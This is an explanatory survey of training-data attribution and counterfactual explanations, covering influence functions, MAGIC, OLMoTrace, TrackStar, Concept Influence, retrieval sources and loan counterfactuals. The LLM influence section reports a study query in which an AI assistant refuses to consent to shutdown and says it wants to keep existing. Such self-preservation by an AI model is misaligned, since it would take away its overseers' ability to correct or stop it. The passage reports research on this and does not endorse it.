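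*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The rule averages how much the result changes when each training example is added to those before it, across every possible order of the examples. It is usually used to divide a model's overall accuracy among the examples, but it can also divide a single prediction. For more than a few examples, programs have to estimate the average from a sample of orders.

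The scores differ even for the three-point line. The table shows how much each point adds to the prediction at x = 2. The Shapley values assume that a model with no data predicts zero.

| Score | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | −0.09 | −0.37 | +0.46 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | −0.10 | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Term in the representer sum | +0.14 | +0.57 | +2.57 |
| Shapley value | +0.60 | +0.39 | +2.29 |

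The first two rows give (2, 2) a negative score and the last two give it a positive one. Both are correct because they measure different things. The last two rows split the prediction of 3.29 among the points, apart from rounding, and (2, 2) supplies 0.57 of it. The first two measure the effect of deleting a point. Without (2, 2), the other two points would take over its share and push the prediction higher.

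Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many disagreements between attribution methods arise because the methods estimate different quantities. They trained a classifier of clothing images simple enough that they could calculate each quantity accurately. The ranking of training examples from a single training step had almost no correlation with the one from an influence function, which assumes that training settles at a new lowest point of the loss. Rankings also changed when they measured the effect on the model's raw score for a class instead of the loss. Better approximations would not remove these differences, so a user who sees "the most influential example" also needs to know which quantity the program calculated.

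Scores for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. Suppose the data held the point (3, 6) twice. Deleting one copy would lower the prediction at x = 2 by only 0.28, because the other copy would still keep the line high, but deleting both would lower it by 1.57. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that influence functions add up individual scores and so leave out such interactions. A list of the top examples may then fill up with near-copies of each other. The paper scores a group by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it, which favours varied groups. Their score depends on the training inputs and not on the recorded answers, so it would be the same if the third point were (3, 3) and would not help in spotting the typing error.

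### Checking the scores by retraining

Researchers now usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They delete a random part of the training data, often 1%, and use the method to predict the query's loss or output after retraining. They then retrain the model and measure the real value. After repeating this for many random deletions, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the deletions correctly, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance.

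The score doesn't measure the size of the effects. The influence function predicts that deleting each of the three points in turn will give outputs of 3.38, 3.65 and 2.83 at x = 2, while refitting gives 3.38, 3.80 and 2.00. The order is the same, so the influence function scores a perfect 1 even though it misses most of the third point's effect.

### The dispute over deep networks

Koh and Liang's test on a tiny neural network, with only 2,616 weights, was encouraging. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one query, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by deleting one image at a time and continuing training from the existing weights, rather than retraining from scratch.

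In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi tested influence functions on deeper networks and called the estimates fragile. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Basu and colleagues found accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, how strongly training penalised large weights, and the choice of query.

Bae and colleagues accepted that influence function estimates match retraining poorly, and traced the mismatch to five sources. First, retraining normally starts from random weights, while the influence function describes a small move from the current ones. Second, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Third, training usually stops early, so some of the change after retraining comes only from training for longer. The last two sources are errors from treating a curved response as straight and from solving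 the equations approximately. In most of their networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

They concluded that influence functions closely approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained network and lets its loss on the deleted example rise, while penalising changes in its other predictions and large changes in its weights. They trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits, deleted random training images one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three measured effects. The table gives the correlations.

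| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions for each network, the exact figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but they clearly differ from the third. The reply defends the mathematics better than it defends its use for explanation. The substitute quantity can still help find wrongly labelled data, because a mislabelled example tends to stand out either way. But an applicant who asks whether the bank would have approved the loan without a certain file is asking about retraining, and Basu, Pope and Feizi's finding still applies to that question. Later work has largely adopted the reformulation. *Studying Large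 Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, introduces it as a response to the original formula's poor results in practice.

### Randomness and near-exact attribution

Part of the mismatch comes from retraining itself. Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. These differences can easily hide the effect of deleting one example. *LoRIF* (2026) reports measuring this effect for 50 training passages by training a small language model once with all the data and once without each passage, for each of 50 random seeds, a total of 2,550 runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity to random choices among the reasons to doubt whether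 leave-one-out retraining is the right target.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separate two questions that are easy to confuse because training involves randomness. The first is how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without certain data. The second is how this particular model would have behaved if the data had been different but every random choice had been the same. The second question has an exact answer, because fixing the starting weights and the order of the data makes the training run repeatable. It is also closer to what a person affected by an output wants to know, since one particular model produced that output.

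The MAGIC method calculates the influence function without assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. It works backwards through the recorded training run. At each step, it calculates how the final output depends on the model's weights and how the weight given to each training example affected them. Adding up these effects across all steps gives the exact rate at which the output changes as an example's weight changes.

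When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plots.

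"Exact" here refers to the rate of change, so for the three-point line the exact influence function is still 0.46 and the true effect is still 1.29. The approximation works well when a deletion changes little, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that accuracy declined when they deleted up to 20% of the data. Their tests also delete random groups, 500 pictures at a time for the image classifier. The results are good evidence for the scores taken together, but weaker evidence for the two or three top-ranked pictures that a user would see.

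The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much as training the model once, so explaining 1,000 refusals would take a bank the equivalent of at least 3,000 training runs. A single query on the image classifier, however, took only 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. Those two methods need roughly the same computation however many queries there are, so they become the faster choice when there are many. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, and standard procedures often need adjusting first. Training for a few hundred steps before the analysis starts can fix this, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

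### Marking the part of the image that mattered

Even a correctly identified training image may contain several objects, and the user can't tell which one mattered. Bacha and George's training feature attribution marks the relevant region. It first scores each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's gradient, which indicates whether a training step on one would reduce the loss on the other. It then calculates how sensitive that score is to small changes in each pixel of the training image and displays the result as a heat map.

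They tested it on a network that recognises objects in photographs. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the query was a picture of a person, and the dog when the query was a picture of a dog. An ordinary heat map shows which parts of the query influenced the output, but doesn't trace that influence back to the training data. An ordinary influence score identifies the training photograph but not the relevant part of it. Bacha and George also report that the method exposed a shortcut in which a network relied on a patch in the training images instead of the object.

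The heat map is only as reliable as the gradient similarity score it is based on. That score approximates the effect of one further training step, and Li and colleagues found that it can rank examples very differently from an influence function. Bacha and George chose it because it takes little compute and had passed Hanawa and colleagues' tests of whether the examples make sense to people. They report checking the maps by masking parts of the training images and retraining, which is a more demanding test than judging by eye whether the highlighted region looks right.

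### History rather than computation

After training, the line's output at x = 2 is calculated as 1.643 × 2, without using the three training points. Fitting a line to the single point (14, 23) instead would produce an identical model, with the same slope of 23/14, but all the influence would belong to that one point. Influence therefore describes how training produced the model and cannot by itself describe how the model computes an output.

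The training examples that shaped an output provide information about the model itself, unlike a similar case chosen by comparing raw features. They are useful to an engineer looking for bad data, or to an applicant who suspects that the bank's files contain errors. They don't show the applicant how the model weighs income against debt.

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) try to connect a network's training history to its computation. They prove that a network's output is the sum of its output before training, a correction for the penalty on large weights, and many contributions, each from one training example, at one training step, through one weight. When calculated finely enough, this sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks, but a coarser calculation matched only 75% of the decisions for one of them. Adding up the contributions for a single weight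 shows how much that weight matters. When they deleted the lowest-scoring weights from an image network, it kept about as much accuracy as it did under an established method for shrinking networks.

The full set of contributions has an entry for every combination of step, weight, example and output, so it is too large to store except for small models. Users can add up the entries for a whole layer or a whole stage of training to find out where in the network a training example had an effect, but they would still have to work out what that part of the network does.

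## Tracing a language model's text to its training data

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns from text that can total trillions of tokens. After training, it computes each new token from its weights. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Space Needle in Seattle opened for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user asks where the claim came from. The user might see training text that contains the same words, or training text whose removal would have changed what the model wrote. If the chatbot searches the web, the user might instead see the documents it fetched while writing the answer.

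A document can have one of these relations to the answer without having the others. For example, a travel page might contain the exact sentence but have had almost no effect on the model, because the same fact appeared thousands of times elsewhere in the training data.

### Searching trillions of tokens for an exact match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and works on OLMo, Ai2's family of language models, whose training data is public. The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Any developer could run the same search on its own model, but outsiders often can't, because the training data is secret.

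OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs in the training data. A match must not run past the end of a sentence, break a word in two, or lie inside a longer match. Comparing every stretch of the answer with the whole training set would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index prepared in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training data in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the training data were only "the tower opened for the world fair", the index would be:

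1. fair
2. for the world fair
3. opened for the world fair
4. the tower opened for the world fair
5. the world fair
6. tower opened for the world fair
7. world fair

Suppose the model writes "the tower opened in 1962". Alphabetically, this falls between entries 4 and 5. One of these two entries always has the longest match, so OLMoTrace checks only those. Entry 4 shares three words with the answer and entry 5 shares one, so the longest match is "the tower opened". OLMoTrace does the same for every other starting point in the answer and drops matches such as "tower opened" that lie inside a longer one. Even with trillions of entries, a lookup takes only about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list still to search.

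Most answers contain too many matches to display, so OLMoTrace keeps about one for every 20 tokens. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the training data have a product of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Two tokens that each occur once in a million have a product of one in a trillion, so a rare two-word name outranks a longer run of common words. An earlier version kept the longest matches, and the documents it found were less relevant.

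For each remaining match, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that is higher when a document contains words from the question and answer, especially rare ones. The user sees the matches highlighted in the answer next to a list of documents, with stronger colours for higher scores. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.5 seconds on average.

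The tool finds every match, but many of the matching documents are of little use. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. It judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be on the right topic and the rest to be on a broader or different one.

### What a match leaves open

An exact match proves that the training data contained the words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. They do suggest using the tool to check facts, with the user opening the original web page and judging whether it is reliable.

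In one example, OLMo solves a competition mathematics problem, and OLMoTrace finds one line of the calculation, 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210, word for word in the training data. The model may have memorised that line or learned to work out such values, and the match doesn't show which.

Matches can also be mostly outside the part of an answer that someone wants explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the largest OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so it would contain few matching tokens anyway. Still, someone who wanted to know why the model judged an act wrong would mostly see where its phrasing appears in the training data.

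The lack of a match also doesn't show that a passage is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests whether tools can find the source of code after somebody has renamed its variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own tool on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower out of 100 on mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives a search full marks for ranking the true source first, half for second, a third for third, and so on.

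### Influence in large language models

Researchers used influence functions to learn which training text affected a model. Before 2023, the largest network anyone had applied them to had 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

In one query from the study, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down, but refuses and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages were related to the query only by shared words such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. They included a scene from a novel in which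 a ship's computer named Hal talks with the crew who are about to leave it, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, so showing a user the Hal scene could wrongly suggest that the assistant was copying it. For a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even a passage that states the answer can have little effect. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", one of the most influential passages for the largest model says that the Consumer Price Index is a common measure of inflation. They estimated that training on one more copy of this passage would make the model only about 6% more likely to give that answer, and that removing the passage would lower the probability by about as much.

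A passage had noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A text that states the same fact in the reverse order may therefore have almost no influence.

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages. Checking the estimates by retraining would have taken too much compute. The assistant's replies came from a larger model with further training, while the influence scores were computed for smaller models without it. The Hal scene may therefore help explain why a model could produce such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it.

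### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to generate a fact. Researchers usually scored fact-tracing methods by whether they found text that states the fact, which doesn't test whether that text caused the model to generate it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the two separately. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. Like other influence methods, their method, TrackStar, computes the gradient of the loss for each passage and for the query. It then scales down components that are large for most examples, including those produced by wording that all the queries share, and compresses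 each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the compressed gradients of the passage and the query, which ignores their size. Otherwise, long passages would rank near the top for any query, because they tend to have large gradients. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes, but the program computes them only once and can reuse them for any query.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a method finds passages that state a fact by having another model check each passage. They tested influence by giving the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaged over the top ten passages. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a neural network that represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can search by meaning.

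| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Plain keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and already knew which ones stated each fact. Training on those raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices, so the gap isn't due to keyword search picking poor statements of the facts.

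Some of the passages TrackStar picks support a prediction only indirectly. The model correctly predicted that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably used the name as a sign that the man was Ethiopian. When asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, it could draw on a passage that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages seem unrelated to the prediction. For the prediction that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. Sometimes the top passage does state the fact. In slides for a 2025 talk, Chang and colleagues show that the top passage for Jacques-Louis David's birthplace says he was born in Paris.

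The probability test likely favours TrackStar, though, because TrackStar compares gradients and a training step moves the weights along a gradient, so the test measures something close to what the method calculates. The test also measures how much a finished model would still gain from training on a passage. A model that has already learned a fact from pages that state it may gain little from training on one again, and Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts. So their result doesn't mean that pages stating a fact were unimportant when the model first learned it.

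TrackStar's passages were also more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. The two kinds of source may therefore overlap more in today's larger models, although the gap was still wide in the largest model tested.

Influence can be useful even when the model seems to be wrong. For 28.5% of the 1,592 answers marked as mistakes, TrackStar found a passage stating the model's answer, and many of these answers turned out to be acceptable. For example, the model answered that Victoria Park was in the United Kingdom, while the answer key listed Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the other mistakes, the passages mentioned only part of the query or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

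The software library documented in Bergson's *Trackstar* can now run such a search from start to finish with a single command, but the user still needs the model's weights and training data.

### Evidence that influence estimates fail

An influence method can do much worse when it has to search more text. In tests by Chang and colleagues, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, the usual test at the time, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

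Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found failures on small datasets too. They studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised dataset, and checked whether the highest-scoring training example belonged to the same category as the query. They compared three influence methods with a simple similarity search on the model's latent representations. The table shows how often each method picked an example from the right category for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights.

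| Training data | Influence methods | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing five emotions | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Ten kinds of grammatical change | 14–39% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| 20 harmful and 230 harmless requests | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

A training example's category doesn't show whether the example influenced the output. In Koh and Liang's experiment with photographs, pictures of dogs helped a network recognise a clownfish, and this test would have counted them as errors. Li and colleagues did not remove single examples and retrain, so the first two rows of the table don't prove that the similarity search found the true causes. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and the similarity search's selection produced better models for emotions and grammar. That is evidence of which examples are useful for training,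 but it doesn't show which one changed a particular answer.

A model fine-tuned only on harmless requests complied with 0.5% of harmful ones, while a model whose fine-tuning data also included 20 harmful examples complied with 90%. Together, those 20 examples clearly caused the change. Yet when the second model gave instructions for insider trading, one influence method ranked an example about recycling paper as the main source, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The similarity search returned an example about stealing someone's identity.

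Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The damping that makes the influence calculation possible can outweigh the curvature information in such large models. Fine-tuning also may not have reached a minimum of the loss. Their most basic objection is that influence functions track changes in the weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved the weights equally far, by 0.13 on their measure, but only the harmful examples made the model dangerous.

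A whole document may also be the wrong unit to score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues looked for the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Some of these documents had scored highly because of common function words or a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless text, so a user shown a top-scoring document could easily have been looking at a harmless one. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

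### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Someone who sees a chatbot give cruel advice may care less about that reply than about where the tendency came from. Influence scores for a single reply are poorly suited to this, since they also pick up its incidental wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, score training examples by their effect on a trait such as cruelty or flattery. They represent the trait by a list of numbers v, called a direction, which they find by comparing the model's latent representations of text with and without the trait, or take from a second network trained to separate such patterns. Multiplying v and the latent representation h(q) entry by entry and adding up the results measures how strongly the trait is present. That measure takes the place of the model's output in the influence formula:

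score = ∇[v · h(q)] · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. An ordinary influence function gave its highest rankings to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cookery. Concept Influence ranked examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, which are much closer to what worried the user.

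Kowal and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a model on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, because this kind of training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again, and had another language model rate how "evil" the new model's replies were. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. This is stronger evidence that the scores identify influential data than a list of plausible-looking examples, but it shows the effect of groups of examples, not individual ones, and depends on the judge model's ratings.

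A much faster method measures only how strongly each training example shows the trait, v · h(z). It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples looked nothing like the trait, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems. But it gave the best result on a real collection of conversations. Training on the 5% of conversations it rated safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, with an evil rating of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. On the same collection, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, and better when more was kept.

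The user has to choose the trait in advance, and the quality of the result depends on how well the direction represents that trait. Concept Influence can help explain why a model tends to give cruel advice, but not why a particular reply mentioned free-speech law.

Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution mainly to decide what to train on next. Methods that need less computation can also select good data, but attribution may reveal which property of the data made it useful, so they conclude that "its distinctive utility is explanation". Their argument concerns developers, who can test such a property on new data. They report no experiments of their own, and they caution that an understandable pattern among influential documents may not be what the model depended on. A chatbot user who sees two or three of those documents cannot test whether the model depended on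 the pattern.

### Documents fetched while the model writes

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A retrieved document can therefore affect the answer, and one can test whether it did by removing it and running the model again, which takes far less computation than retraining. OLMoTrace searches only after the answer is complete, so the documents it finds cannot have affected the answer through the model's input.

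A list of fetched documents shows what the model had available, but includes no such test. The model may have written a particular claim from what it learned in training, or misread a document that says something else. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) notes earlier findings that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations. A reader can at least open the document and see whether it supports the claim. If the page on the Space Needle gives the date as 1962, the reader has some reason to believe the answer, even if the model never used the page.

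Łajewska and Balog tested how explaining an answer's sources and limitations affects trust. They recruited 21 crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to 30 questions. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The weaker one covered a single aspect of the topic or relied only on the model's training. Participants first said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. Depending on the question, the explanation listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or said whether the answer left out important aspects.

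Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 comparisons. Links for individual statements produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23, and notes on coverage 19.

The explanations included warnings as well as documents, though. An answer that came from the model's training alone was labelled as having "no traceable origin" or as making claims that readers could not reliably check. These warnings may have contributed as much to the improvement as the sources did, and few commercial chatbots would label their own answers this way. The study also didn't test wrong answers that come with respectable-looking sources, the case where showing sources could do harm. Six of the 21 participants completed every set of questions and so supplied 180 of the 300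 comparisons.

Even with the warnings, participants failed to favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Their comments partly explain this. They liked clear answers, specific examples and practical advice, and several said that sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film. Not all of these choices were mistakes, since an answer written without documents can still be correct. Participants took sources seriously for factual questions, and one wrote that an answer's quoted sources "look authoritative".

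## Cases that would have changed the output and cases that would not

An influential example shows how an output depends on the training data, while a counterfactual shows how it depends on the query. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and alters the query until the decision changes. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review of the field, describes counterfactuals as answers to the question "Why f(x) and not c′?", where f(x) is the model's output and c′ is an output it could have given instead.

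The refused applicant earns 40,000 euros and owes 25,000. With everything else unchanged, the model would have approved the loan if the debt had been below 20,000 euros, or if the income had been above 50,000. It would still have refused at an income of 49,000 (a semi-factual). All three statements are true, but each would give the applicant a different impression of the decision.

### Searching for the closest approval

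Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, showed that a program can find counterfactuals with the same techniques that train a model. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts an invented case x′ to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the query, y′ is the output the user wanted, and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises moving away from the query. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

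For the lender, let y′ be a score of zero, the decision boundary, and let d be the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 1, the best compromise is an income of 41,667 euros and a debt of 21,667, which still scores −0.17. With λ = 10, it is 41,961 and 21,078, which scores −0.02. As λ grows, the answer approaches the nearest point on the boundary, 42,000 and 21,000. To get an approval, one would set y′ slightly above zero.

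With a complicated model, the search can get stuck at a case that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

The choice of distance matters more than the choice of search technique. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature normally varies:

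d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each borrower's income and the median income. For the lender's six borrowers it is 15,000 euros for income and 5,000 for debt, so a change of 15,000 in income counts as much as a change of 5,000 in debt. The table shows the closest point on the boundary under three distances.

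| Distance | Income (euros) | Debt (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 42,000 | 21,000 |
| Sum of changes | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Sum of changes, each divided by its MAD | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The model is the same in every row. The weighted sum favours a change in income because the six borrowers' incomes vary more than their debts, so the explanation depends partly on who else borrowed from the lender. Each sum changes only one feature here, as such sums tend to do, while the straight-line distance changes both income and debt.

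Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the weighted sum, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

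The search also gave race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each allowed value and keeping the closer result. The counterfactuals for both black students among their five examples changed race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

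### Invented cases and real ones

A program can search the files for the nearest unlike neighbour instead of inventing a case. For this applicant it is A, who has the same income and owes 15,000 euros. A is a real borrower, so the case is possible. But A is more than twice as far from the applicant as the nearest point on the boundary, and A's debt is 5,000 euros lower than approval requires. Without A's file, the nearest unlike neighbour would be D, who earns 60,000 euros, 10,000 more than the applicant would need.

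The applicant is also lucky that A differs in only one feature. In a file with dozens of features, the nearest person with a different decision will usually differ in many of them. Poché and colleagues cite a finding that good real counterfactuals are rare because most datasets have too few cases near any given query.

Invented images have a different problem, because the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer is often too small to see. Engineers call an image changed this way an adversarial example and use it to test how robust a model is. It fits the definition of a counterfactual, but a viewer learns nothing from two pictures that look the same. Methods that produce visible changes, including those that alter X-rays, generally use a second network to draw the new picture. Poché and colleagues object that this uses one model to explain another, and report that even recent methods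 often fail to produce realistic images.

### Requirements that conflict

Researchers mostly agree on what a good counterfactual should be like:

| Requirement | Meaning | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model decides differently | A debt of 19,000 euros qualifies and 21,000 does not |
| Proximity | The case is close to the query | A debt of 19,000 is better than 5,000 |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Only the debt changes |
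| Plausibility | The case is realistic | It could be a real borrower's file |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals differ from each other | One lowers the debt and another raises the income |
| Actionability | The person can make the change | The applicant can pay off debt but can't become younger |

A program usually can't satisfy all of these at once. The closest point on the lender's boundary is at a distance of 0.45 and changes two features, while the closest one that changes only debt is at 0.50. Real cases are plausible but rarely close. A diverse set has to include cases other than the closest one, and each extra case gives outsiders more information about a model that the lender may want to keep secret.

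Limiting counterfactuals to actionable changes can hide part of the reason for a decision. Suppose the lender's rule also subtracted points from anyone over 50. A program that leaves age out of its search because nobody can change it would suggest that a 55-year-old pay off some debt. That advice is practical, but a person who wanted to challenge the decision would not learn from it that age had counted against them. A counterfactual that changed their age would give them that evidence, although they couldn't follow it as advice.

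### True of the model, false as advice

"If your income had been above 50,000 euros" describes only what the model would do if that number changed and the others stayed the same, but applicants are likely to read it as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn of this gap between a model's features and real-world actions. Suppose the applicant takes a 51,000-euro job far from home and borrows 6,000 euros to buy a car. The debt is now 31,000 euros and the score is 5.1 − 6.2 = −1.1, slightly worse than before.

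Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, and they defend this on two grounds. First, people can use counterfactuals to check their records. If an applicant reads that a debt below 20,000 would have been enough for approval, but actually owes 12,000, the applicant knows that the lender has the wrong figure. Correcting one entry in a file does not change the others, so assuming independence is reasonable here. Second, they argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public.

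That defence is convincing for checking records but much less convincing for giving advice. In another of their demonstrations, a network scores women's risk of diabetes, and one woman's counterfactual is that her score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. Insulin levels don't change in isolation, and a drug that changed hers might not change her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that experts choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from a causal model.

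The lender may also replace the model before the applicant returns. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that developers can often build several models that perform equally well on the same task, which makes it unclear which model's counterfactuals to use. Suppose the applicant reduces the debt to 19,900 euros, but a retrained model subtracts 2.1 times the debt instead of twice the debt. The score is 4 − 2.1 × 1.99 = −0.18, and the model rejects the application again. If the applicant had matched borrower A's debt of 15,000 euros, the score would be +0.85. The closest counterfactual leaves the least margin for such changes, so an applicant planning ahead would do better with a more distant one.

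People may also apply a counterfactual to cases it doesn't cover. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from a single case to unrelated ones and become overconfident. For example, the applicant might tell a friend who earns 30,000 euros that the lender's debt limit is 20,000 euros, when the limit for that income is 15,000.

### How often methods disagree

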